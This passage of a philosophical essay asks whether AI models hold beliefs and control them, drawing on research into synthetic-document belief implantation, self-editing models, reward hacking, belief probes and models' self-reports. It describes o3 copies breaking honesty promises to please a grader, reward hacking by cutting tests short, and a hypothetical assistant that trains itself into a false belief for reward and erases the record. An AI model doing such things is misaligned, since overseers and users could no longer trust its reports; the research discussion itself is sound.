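This is a fair description of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers, a person or program rates them, and an algorithm makes the highly rated answers more likely. Suppose the assistant is in training with scores of 2 for "refuse" and 0 for "comply", samples the unlikely "comply", and gets a reward of −1. In the simplest version of the method, with a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, "refuse" rises by 0.88 and "comply" falls by 0.88. The gap widens from 2 to 3.76, so an answer the model generated, rather than one found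 in human text, has raised the chance of refusing next time from 88% to nearly 98%.

Training after pretraining can greatly change the probabilities a model gives to its outputs. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of the open model OLMo 3 to pick a digit at random. The version with only pretraining gave no digit a probability above 14%, while the version trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. The further training made the model worse at this task, but it also meant that the probabilities no longer simply reflected what the model had learned in pretraining. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) finds that models' samples tend to shift from what is statistically normal towards an implicit ideal, and compares this to human decision-making.

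Mele's other reply to the luck objection is that people can be responsible for their present odds of acting badly because their own past acts shaped those odds. Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, where the assistant's earlier outputs shaped its odds of refusing. But someone else decided which outputs to reward, and Keshet can say that the model's resulting goals belong to whoever made that decision.

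### Goals on loan

Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, develops that thought using the work of the philosopher Charles Taylor. A computer calculates a payroll only because people use it for that. If someone used the same program to calculate pi, the computer would be calculating pi. Its purpose is derivative, while people and animals have original purposes because things matter to them. Dai grants that Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide a model's training, may approximate asking what kind of agent to be. But she still counts the purpose as derivative because people wrote the principles.

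The payroll example doesn't carry over well to the folder, because the deletion has the same effect on the disk however anyone interprets it. People also get many of their purposes from parents and teachers, so an outside origin can't be enough to make a purpose derivative. Dai concedes, too, that nobody can verify whether an AI system lacks original purpose, which leaves her with the same difficulty as Keshet.

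Dai's other argument doesn't depend on the distinction. Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a responsible agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. Dai argues that a system might represent moral judgements in great detail and still lack that control. It can generate the text "action A is better than action B" without taking either action. Porter's test with the self-driving car is open to the same objection.

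But Dai accepts that within text generation "relevant control does exist", and thinks this matters little because the harms in question are narrow. That view was easier to defend when models mostly produced text for people to read. An assistant's delete command is also text, and software carries it out. If a model controls which text it generates, it is hard to deny that it controls whether it issues the command, though it may not control what the command does once it reaches a directory junction.

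### Who directs the inquiry

Woodruff and Hewitt (2026), in *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models*, argue that a language model's outputs aren't knowledge because they lack reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment. Woodruff and Hewitt use the psychologist Keith Stanovich's model of the mind, which separates automatic processes, the capacity to compute, and a reflective level that governs both. They credit language models with strong abilities of the first two kinds, such as recognising patterns and developing hypotheses, but hold that reflective control "remains a distinctly human function". *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly denies that models form beliefs, weigh evidence or monitor their own errors.

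These claims are easier to test than Keshet's. An experimenter could give the assistant access to a backup log with today's date and a second file showing that the log is faulty. The test would be whether the assistant looks for the second file, changes its conclusion, and keeps to the new one when a user pushes back without giving a reason. An assistant that did all this reliably would be doing much of what reflective regulation is supposed to do. Woodruff and Hewitt could reply that it was following a routine it was trained to follow, but many people also learned to check their sources because a teacher made them. Woodruff and Hewitt treat the limits of current models as design problems, which suggests that a different design might reduce them.

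## The case that AI could choose its beliefs more directly than people can

A different design might also give a system more control over its beliefs than people have over theirs. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) raises this possibility while asking who is responsible for the beliefs an AI system forms. One of its examples is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours, and a score of 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man with two armed robberies on his record.

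A judge who saw the two defendants this way might offer two excuses. The first is that people can't choose their beliefs, a view called doxastic involuntarism, and so shouldn't be blamed for them. The second is that people have limited time, memory and reasoning ability, so they rely on generalisations about groups. Ma and Valton argue that both excuses apply less well to AI. AI systems process information faster, have larger memories and, in their view, are less prone to some errors of reasoning, though they note that many systems take shortcuts too. Future systems might also have more voluntary control over their beliefs. Ma and Valton give the example of an artificial agent that can delete information from its memory, which people can't do directly. Such a system might be more responsible for its beliefs than a person is.

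They don't think this describes current AI systems. They concede that these systems may lack the kind of agency that voluntary control requires, and for now they hold the designers and deployers responsible. They would also accept saying only that AI systems have "belief-like states". They use "belief" to mean, roughly, a disposition to reason and act as if something were true.

The example of deletion suits some systems better than others. Ma and Valton illustrate AI belief with a belief network, in which each belief is a separate node with a probability attached and is easy to delete. A language model has no separate node for each thing it has learned, because training spreads what it learns across the weights. Deletion also only removes things, so if the assistant deletes its note that the backup failed, it doesn't thereby believe that the backup worked. Still, this is more than Nadia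 can do, because once she has read the log, she can't decide to be undecided about whether the backup failed.

### Four ways for a system to change its own beliefs

A system could change its beliefs by at least four kinds of act, and at present somebody else has to permit each of them.

- **Editing a memory file.** An assistant that can write to its own file of memories could delete the line about the failed backup, and its next conversation would start without it. The provider decides whether the assistant can write there.
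- **Choosing what enters its context.** A coding agent picks which files to open. If it never opens the backup log, the log can't affect what it says. Users and providers decide which files it can reach.
- **Seeking evidence.** The assistant could restore one file from the backup to see whether it works. For this it needs permission to run commands.
- **Writing its own training data.** The assistant could write text about the backup, and training on that text could change its weights. Whoever runs the training has to agree.

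People have their own versions of the first three. They tear pages out of diaries, leave letters unopened and check whether the door is locked. The last has no close human counterpart, although Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, compare it to a student who rewrites a lecture as notes before an exam. Their method, called SEAL, works like this:

1. The model reads a short passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
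2. A program trains the model on that list.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program repeats this with several lists for each passage, and then trains the model to write more lists like the one that led to the best answers.

The model Zweiger and colleagues used answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training. Training it on the passage alone raised its score only to 33.5%. Training on lists it wrote itself raised the score to 39.7%, and to 47.0% once it had learned to write better lists. When they trained it on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

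SEAL gives the model some control over how it learns something, but hardly any over what it learns. The researchers chose the passages, the questions and the reward, and their software carried out every update. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a "self-edit" much more broadly, as any procedure, including arbitrary code, that a system specifies for modifying itself. But its experiments also let the model produce only training data and settings for a fixed kind of update. A model that could choose or invent its own passages would have far more influence over what it ended up believing.

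### Eighty dollars for a belief

Researchers have tried inventing the passages, though they do this to models rather than letting models do it to themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the claim as true, at a cost of about $80. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. This method is known as synthetic document finetuning.

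One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model could learn to recite this without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues tested for more than recitation. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They asked it to find the errors in a text that made the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity whether it represented a statement as true.

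The more plausible claims passed most of these tests. The models used them in tasks that seemed unrelated and maintained them when challenged, and some tried to persuade the opponent. Letting a reasoning model think critically about a claim for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. Claims that the researchers only put in the prompt also influenced the answers, but the model often abandoned them under pressure.

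Training was less effective at implanting absurd claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Stricter probes, whose training included other implanted claims, could still identify most of the false claims. They missed only the most plausible ones, which concerned events shortly before or after the end of the model's original training data. Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe can also succeed by detecting quirks of the invented documents, so detecting a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it.

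Alston's example, that the United States is still a British colony, surely belongs with the absurd claims, so a model that accepted his $500 million and trained itself to believe it might do only somewhat better than he would. The model's advantage over people is much larger for plausible falsehoods. Alston thought that reading only one side very rarely produces the intended belief, but training Llama on about 20 million tokens of one-sided text often did produce it.

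The most direct method Slocum and colleagues tried was also the least successful. It alters the particular weights that link a subject to a fact, such as cakes to 350°F, and is the closest thing in a language model to Ma and Valton's idea of reaching into memory and changing one item. It often installed one consequence of the new claim without the others, and making more such edits didn't reliably help.

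### Reciting, acting and learning

An implanted belief can also change how a model acts when honesty conflicts with finishing a task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made pairs of copies from versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during training and had no safety training. They used documents to teach one copy in each pair that the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards finishing the task, and to teach the other that the grader rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. In a late version of o3, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

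This comes close to testing List's first counterfactual, since two copies of one model differ mainly in what they learned about the grader. The test isn't perfectly clean, because in the earlier version both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the talk of honesty in the documents made both copies more honest. But an effect on both copies can't explain the gap of 78 percentage points between the two copies of the later version.

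Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a limit to the influence of such beliefs. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a reward by exploiting a flaw in a task, for example by ending a program before any test can fail. Models that learn to do this sometimes go on to behave badly in other situations, perhaps because they associate cheating with being bad. Telling the model in the prompt that reward hacking is acceptable in this case can prevent that wider bad behavior. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, had already found that training a model on documents that discuss reward hacking can make it reward hack more or less often. So it was reasonable to hope that documents describing reward hacking as harmless would have the same effect as the prompt.

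Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 such documents. It then described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debate and approved of its own hacks. But when they then trained it on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores, where higher is worse, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. In another experiment, documents linking reward hacking to a preference for judging acts by their consequences worked as intended, and the model gave more answers reflecting that preference after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method can add a new association but has trouble overriding an old one, at least in the one model and at the scale they tested.

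The model may still have believed what it said about reward hacking. McHugh's account allows for people who sincerely reject a prejudice and still seem to hold it, and a claim about whether cheating is acceptable is closer to a value than a claim about ovens is. But the result is a problem for any system that tries to edit itself, because even if it reported that the edit had worked, it could be wrong about how it would respond to its next round of training.

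### Believing something only on Tuesdays

Retraining a model for each belief is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim they put in a special tag in its system prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in the tag before each document, and then tested it on new claims. For example, they put in the tag that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked how high above sea level Canada's capital is.

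An answer counted as showing belief only if it relied on the claim without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The original model scored so low partly because it tends to say where it got the claim. In a smaller test, 30% of its answers went along with the tag, but only 8% did so without mentioning it.

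McHugh observed that people can't believe something only on Tuesdays, but this model could come close. With the training settings that Sutradhar and Roger chose, it showed no more belief in the false claims than an untrained model when the tag was absent. Filling the tag only on Tuesdays would therefore produce the belief only on Tuesdays. The researchers filled the tag in their experiments, but an agent with permission to write its own system prompt could also do so.

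It is less certain that the model would then be choosing a *belief*. The claims in the tag held up less well against push-back than claims that each had their own training run. Sutradhar and Roger also point out that a further round of training, which rewarded the model for relying on the claim and never naming its source, could teach it not to mention the tag without making it believe the claim any more than before. However, when they used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into words, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared no more often for claims in the tag than for true ones.

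### Could it still call it a belief?

Suppose a developer offers the assistant a reward for believing that last night's backup worked, although the log shows that it failed. The assistant has permission to train itself, so it writes 40,000 documents about a successful backup, trains on them and collects the reward. Williams's two arguments apply at different points in this process.

The assistant still has the log in its context while it writes the documents. If it understands what it is doing, it can only regard the result as a state it caused in itself, much as a person might cause one by taking a pill, and not as finding out about the backup. This remains true even if it later changes its memory.

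Afterwards, it matters whether the assistant has a record of how it acquired the belief. Suppose its memory file contains the note "I trained myself to believe this, for the reward." Williams would expect the belief to collapse as soon as the assistant read the note and took it seriously. The existing experiments don't quite test this. Llama mostly kept its implanted beliefs when told that it had just been trained on something false, but it wasn't told which belief was false. The model with the tag comes closer, since the source of its belief is always in its context, but it may only have learned not to mention that source.

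If a system read the note, understood it and carried on as before, it would be a doubtful counterexample to Williams. He could reply that the state was no longer functioning as a belief, since the system wasn't treating it as answerable to the facts. Slocum and colleagues count resistance to challenge as a sign of deep belief, which is sensible when the challenge is weak. But a belief that survives excellent evidence against it resembles a delusion, and on McHugh's account the believer has less control over it.

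Erasing the note makes the assistant resemble one of Bennett's Credamites, who will themselves to believe things and then forget doing so. It can treat the claim as an ordinary fact about the disk, and may even be unable to work out what happened. After taking steps to make a false claim less prominent, Slocum and colleagues asked their models which false claim they had recently learned, and the models mostly couldn't identify it. Asking whether they had any surprising beliefs often worked better, so erasing the note doesn't remove every trace.

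The erasure matters because it removes Williams's objection to calling what the assistant has afterwards a belief. But it doesn't show that the assistant believed at will, because the assistant that wanted the reward produced the belief in a later version of itself, which didn't know about the reward.

### Managing a mind from outside

The assistant exercised what Hieronymi calls managerial control, because it acted on its own mind without settling whether the backup worked, and somebody else could have done the same to it. SEAL also fits this description, since the model that learns from the lists doesn't have to be the one that writes them. When a different model, GPT-4.1, wrote the lists, accuracy rose to 46.3%, nearly as high as with the model's own best lists. Zweiger and colleagues suggest giving the job to a separate "teacher" model.

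Similarly, if the assistant writes "backup worked" in its memory file without any evidence, it will probably treat the note as reliable in its next conversation. People can do this to themselves in a small way, for instance by setting a watch ten minutes fast and hoping to forget. Restoring a file from the backup is also managerial control until the result comes in. If the assistant then treats the result as evidence of whether the backup works, its behavior at least looks like evaluative control from outside, as does Nadia's when she reads the log.

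AI systems could therefore be much better than people at managing their beliefs without being better at choosing them in Hieronymi's sense. "More reliably" describes this advantage better than "more directly", since even the successful methods work by giving the system something to read. Ma and Valton might accept this conclusion. By Alston's standard, and probably by Peels's, a system that could reliably retrain itself would control its beliefs, and so would lack one of the excuses people have for theirs.

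### More freedom or less?

The best argument that self-editing would make a system freer concerns beliefs it has good reason to give up. A judge who discovers a prejudice in himself may still have it a year later. A system that found the same prejudice in its own risk scores could write new training data and remove it within a day, if its developers allowed it and the edit went deep enough. On McHugh's account, that would be a gain in control, because the system could react to a reason it could previously only recognise.

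The opposing argument is that being unable to believe something for money protects people. Nadia's manager can pay her to say that the backup worked or to delete the folder, but can't pay her to sincerely believe something false about the log. The assistant in the example lacks this protection, because whoever controls its rewards can change what it believes about the disk. It may then delete the only copy of a thesis while acting sensibly on those beliefs.

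A defender of self-editing could fairly reply that an ability doesn't have to be used, and that people who can lie aren't less free than people who can't. But training tends to strengthen whatever it rewards, and the late version of o3 already acted on its beliefs about the grader far more than the earlier version did. A system like that might soon use the ability to edit its own beliefs.

Odoj's contrast between self-deception and metacognition offers a way to tell the two cases apart. Self-editing could make a system better at both, but erasing the record makes self-deception easier and metacognition harder. A system that kept the record and let others check it could still discover a mistaken edit and reverse it. If the assistant deletes its note about the backup because a test showed it was wrong, it has changed its mind much as Nadia would after reading a newer log. If it deletes the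 same note for a reward and leaves no trace, the next user who asks about the folder will get a confident answer based on the reward rather than on what is on the disk.

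## Whether a model's stated beliefs match the states that guide it

When an AI assistant tells a user that a folder has a backup, the user expects it to keep acting as though the folder has one. That expectation depends on the assistant having a belief that guides its actions, and on its stated belief matching that guiding belief. If it has no guiding belief, accounts of control over belief do not apply to it, and it can at most control what it says.

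### What would count as a belief inside a model

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a state inside a model must meet to count as belief-like. Suppose researchers find a pattern in the assistant's internal activity that seems to mark "this folder has a backup" as true. It could fail in four ways:

- Accuracy: what the state marks as true should mostly be true, at least on questions where the model ought to know the answer. A state that gets half the folders wrong when the logs are clear fails.
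- Coherence: the state should respect logic and survive rewording. A state that marks both "the folder has a backup" and "the folder has no backup" as true fails.
- Uniformity: one way of reading the state should work across subjects. A state that researchers can read for backups but not for calendars fails.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it produces its output. If researchers flip the state from true to false and the assistant treats the folder exactly as before, the state fails.

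Each condition is a matter of degree, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well and because truth is easier to check than reasonableness. A model with one implanted falsehood about oven temperatures could still meet the accuracy requirement.

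Meeting one condition on one set of sentences proves little. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to use a model's internal activity to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but the sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. The probes had found something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones.

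Coherence has the same weakness, because labeling statements by whether most Westerners believe them is about as consistent as labeling them by whether they are true. There is also some evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern that separates true from false statements about cities can differ between positive and negative statements.

Use is the condition closest to control, and it resembles List's first counterfactual. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. Researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. The test is harder to apply in general, because what a model does with a belief also depends on its goals, and a model with the goal of deceiving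 needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does.

### From a board game to a mind

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models represent the world but much less sure that they have beliefs about it. Their main example of representation is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers never gave it the board or the rules, but by probing its internal activity they could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

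A powerful enough probe might compute the board from the list of moves even if the model never did. So the researchers edited the activity that seemed to represent a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the board to predict moves, although it may also rely on a large collection of rules of thumb.

On nearly every theory, beliefs have to combine with desires to produce action, so representing a board isn't enough for a system to have beliefs. Interpretationists such as Dennett look for behaviour that beliefs and desires explain well, while representationalists such as Jerry Fodor look for inner states that play the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein think both could find some evidence for beliefs and desires in current systems. A person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs,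 so producing text is a form of action rich enough for beliefs. Coding agents also break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails.

On the other side, users set these agents' goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that post-training gives models shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than any real deliberation about norms. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. If the assistant treats the same folder differently after a slight change of wording, it is hard to say what the assistant believes about the folder.

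They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different answers. If the second reply is right, contradictory outputs are "evidence of lying, not evidence that the system lacks beliefs." The system would then have beliefs that guide it, but its stated beliefs would not match them. This reply needs independent evidence of a stable underlying state, because otherwise it could explain away any contradiction.

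They also discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that ties belief directly to control:

1. You believe something only if you are obliged to revise it when you get strong evidence against it.
2. You are obliged to do only what you are able to do.
3. So you believe something only if you are able to revise it.

Alston used much the same principle as step 2 to argue that people have no duties about what to believe. Helton instead starts from the premise that people have such duties and infers that they are able to meet them. If she is right, anyone who has a belief has some control over it, in that they can respond to evidence, though they can't believe at will. A model's weights stay fixed while it answers, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this doesn't rule out belief, because models learn within a conversation even if they forget afterwards. If so, the assistant's view of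 this folder, formed from a log it has just read, could be a belief even if what its weights store about backups in general is not.

### One number for each patient

Researchers can test how unstable models really are. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They tested nine models in three domains:

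- Medicine: whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, based on a profile from a US health survey.
- Werewolf: whether a given player in this game of hidden roles is secretly a werewolf, based on the transcript so far.
- Social science: which of two conditions in a survey experiment led to the higher average result.

Each model answered 16 prompts about each of the 500 cases in every domain. It gave a numerical probability for one prompt, chose how likely the event was from multiple-choice options for two, and made a yes-or-no decision for the other 13. Twelve of the decision prompts came in matching sets of three. For example, one was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. Another was a bet that won 9 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. In the third, missing a case was described as nine times as bad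 as screening a healthy person. Anyone who cares only about the expected result should give the same answer to all three.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a number $z$ between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision prompt, they fitted this equation:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a=1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{logit}(z)$$

Here $a=1$ means that the model says yes, and the logit of a probability $p$ is the logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The stronger the belief, the more likely the model is to say yes. The slope $\beta$ sets how sharply the answer switches from no to yes. The switch occurs at $\text{logit}(z) = -\alpha/\beta$, where the model is equally likely to say yes or no.

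One of the patients was a man of 70 with no diabetes, high blood pressure or history of heart disease. Suppose his $z$ is 0.15, which has a logit of −1.735. Suppose also that the model follows the 10% instruction exactly, so that it switches at $z = 0.10$, and that $\beta$ is 4. Then $\alpha$ is 8.79, and the log odds of recommending screening are $8.79 + 4 \times (-1.735) = 1.85$. That is a probability of about 86%. The same sum for the other instructions, and for a model with a slope of only 1, gives these chances of a yes:

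| Screen if the probability is at least | Matching bet | Yes, if β = 4 | Yes, if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | win 19 or lose 1 | 99% | 77% |
| 10% | win 9 or lose 1 | 86% | 61% |
| 20% | win 4 or lose 1 | 20% | 41% |
| 33.3% | win 2 or lose 1 | 2% | 26% |

Both models hold the same belief about the patient, but only the first acts on it reliably. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models behaved more like the first, while weaker ones had shallow, noisy curves.

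To check that the number wasn't just a summary of answers they had already seen, they inferred it from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. They predicted the decisions from the three likelihood answers, and the likelihood answers from the decisions, testing only on cases they hadn't used to fit the equation. For the most capable models, the predictions put roughly 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5). They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers ($R^2$). The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

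These results count against the worry about instability, at least for capable models and this kind of question. One number predicted the answers even though the wording ranged from medical advice to bets, and adding a second number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, an equation fitted on two of the domains also worked well on the third, and an equation fitted on two ways of framing the decision worked on the remaining one.

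The probability a model states also depends on the reasoning it has just written. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities for the same case. This leaves open whether the belief belongs to the model or to the run, but either way, a stated probability is a better guide to decisions that follow the same reasoning than to those that follow different reasoning.

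### Saying 15% and acting on it

Asking a model for a probability works well as a way to find out what it believes. Smolin and Wilder measured how well a model's answers predicted what it would do by how far concordance rose above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the rise achieved by all the other answers together. For instance, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability would give at least 0.86. The stated probability was a much poorer guide to what weak models would do.

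A stated probability can be informative and still be on the wrong scale. If a model said 15% but acted as other models do at 30%, an observer who knew about the gap could predict its decisions perfectly from its statements, but a user who took the 15% literally would be misled. Smolin and Wilder therefore also compared the probability at which each model switched from no to yes with the probability the instructions implied. Of the three models they use as examples, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructions, Qwen3 32B was further off, and Gemma 3 4B, the smallest, was furthest off. Weaker models also often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in other words. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be caution about betting rather than a mistake, but the strongest models hardly did it.

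The order of the questions could matter too, because a model that has just made a decision might give a probability to suit that decision. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) avoids this by asking for the probability in a separate context that mentions no actions or payoffs, and it averages five answers.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test for whether a model withholds information. Suppose the assistant says of every folder that there is a 90% chance of a good backup, but deletes only the folders that really have one. Its actions then track the truth better than its statements do, so if it is acting rationally, it must, in the paper's words, "know more than they say". If a model withholds nothing, its action should give no further information about the truth once we know its stated probability. Smolin and Wilder ran a related check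 using the probability they inferred instead of the stated one, and found that the actions of the most capable models gave little further information. It would be hard for such a model to base its decisions on a second, better-informed belief without failing this check.

### The reason a model gives and the reason that moved it

A model's claims about itself, such as why it chose one option over another, are less reliable than its claims about a patient's probability of kidney disease. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. The attributes for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

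Freedman and Toni used 400 such problems in each domain to estimate how much weight a model gave each attribute. They could then work out which attribute had contributed most to a new choice. Suppose a model's weights are 0.9 for efficacy, 0.5 for safety and 0.7 for durability. Drug A is one step better than the other drug on efficacy, two steps better on safety and one step worse on durability, and the two are equal on adherence. The contributions are +0.9, +1.0 and −0.7, so the model should choose A. Safety contributes most to that choice, even though efficacy has the largest weight.

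The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on held-out problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. But the attribute the model named had the most influence on its choices only 61.0% of the time. This figure ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policies when it could reason first. Asking the models to score each attribute separately gave almost the same overall result.

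In some of these mismatches, the top two attributes contributed almost equally, as in the example above, where a model that named efficacy wouldn't be far wrong. The model's answer differed from the main driver 42% of the time when the top two contributions were closest, and 11% of the time when they were furthest apart. Models also named sensible attributes. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, models almost never said that symmetry had mattered most.

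Close calls don't explain every mismatch. In 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the driver they had calculated, Freedman and Toni removed one or the other from the prompt and asked again. Removing the calculated driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the named attribute changed it 36.0% of the time. The required format may partly explain the mismatches. The model had to write its choice before the attribute, so when it answered without reasoning, the stated reason came too late to influence the choice.

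Suppose an AI assistant has two reasons to stop a task, a failed backup and the presence of a clinic's records. It could say it stopped because of the failed backup when it actually stopped because of the records. Removing the failed backup from the context and running the assistant again would be a better test of which reason had an effect than relying on its explanation.

### What an assistant would do

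A user might also ask the assistant whether it would ever delete a folder without checking for a backup. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how much a model's answers to such questions reveal about that model. They used nine evaluations of behaviour, including sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning. They measured how often each model behaved a certain way in various situations and asked it to predict those rates. Then they calculated a correlation to check whether the predictions were higher where the real rates were higher, with 1 being perfect and 0 meaning no relation.

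| How they predicted a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model describes itself, given its own record in other situations | +0.19 |
| The model describes itself, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The same questions about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
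| Other models describe themselves, given the exact test questions | +0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | +0.53 |

More information improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself didn't. When a model was given the exact questions, its predictions fitted its own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25. Even when a model saw its own record, a different model that read the same record predicted the first model's behaviour better. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned a theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves.

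Models did give more flattering answers when the question was about themselves. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

A weak correlation between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be no differences to describe. Models did behave much alike on the test of factual knowledge, where they mostly found the same subjects hard. But they differed a great deal in how they followed policies as agents, and their self-descriptions were no better there. Larger models weren't detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves, although the results were too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour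 in the records, but the training changed that behaviour, so their descriptions partly fitted how they had behaved before training.

People have a similar weakness. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their own choices with general theories about what influences anyone, and that these explanations are no more accurate than an outsider's. This doesn't mean that people have no beliefs. A model can have a well-organised belief about a patient and a poor idea of its own habits, because the patient's profile is in the context and its habits usually aren't. So the assistant's claim that it would never delete a folder without checking is weak evidence of what it will do. Its next decision is much more likely to fit its estimate that this backup has a 15% chance of being bad.

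### The feather and the flight

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside models partly because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work well on models. Economists, for example, pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, disagree about the order and think researchers should study a model's behavior before looking inside it. They use a comparison from neuroscience, in which someone who studied a single ostrich feather would never discover flight, and would have to watch birds fly before it made sense to ask what feathers contribute.

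Their main argument is about acceptance, as when Nadia acts on her manager's word without believing it. An accepted claim can guide behaviour, fit with other claims and be used across many subjects, so an internal state could meet most or all of the four conditions without being a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. If only the stakes change, acceptance may change, but belief does not, because it follows the evidence. A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false cannot detect this difference. It would also have trouble with a model whose beliefs were fragmented, so that it believed one thing while writing code and another while giving advice.

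Friedman and Duede therefore want what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. To test whether an assistant believes a claim or only accepts it for the sake of a decision, an experimenter could show it the same backup log for two folders, one full of old screenshots and the other containing the only copy of a thesis. If the assistant believes what the log shows, it should give the same probability of a good backup both times but be more careful with the thesis. If it gives a lower probability for the thesis, it may only be accepting whatever is convenient for the decision. Smolin and Wilder come close to this test by varying the stakes of the decisions widely, but they asked for probabilities only in prompts that mentioned no stakes.

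Behavioural evidence can also miss a mismatch. A model that consistently said 15% and acted on 15% while some internal state registered 60% would look sincere, and only someone who examined or altered that state could find out. Friedman and Duede don't reject such work, but say it can't provide most of the explanation. It seems most useful once behaviour has shown what to look for, such as a state that rises and falls with the number Smolin and Wilder inferred.

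### Coherent for the wrong reasons

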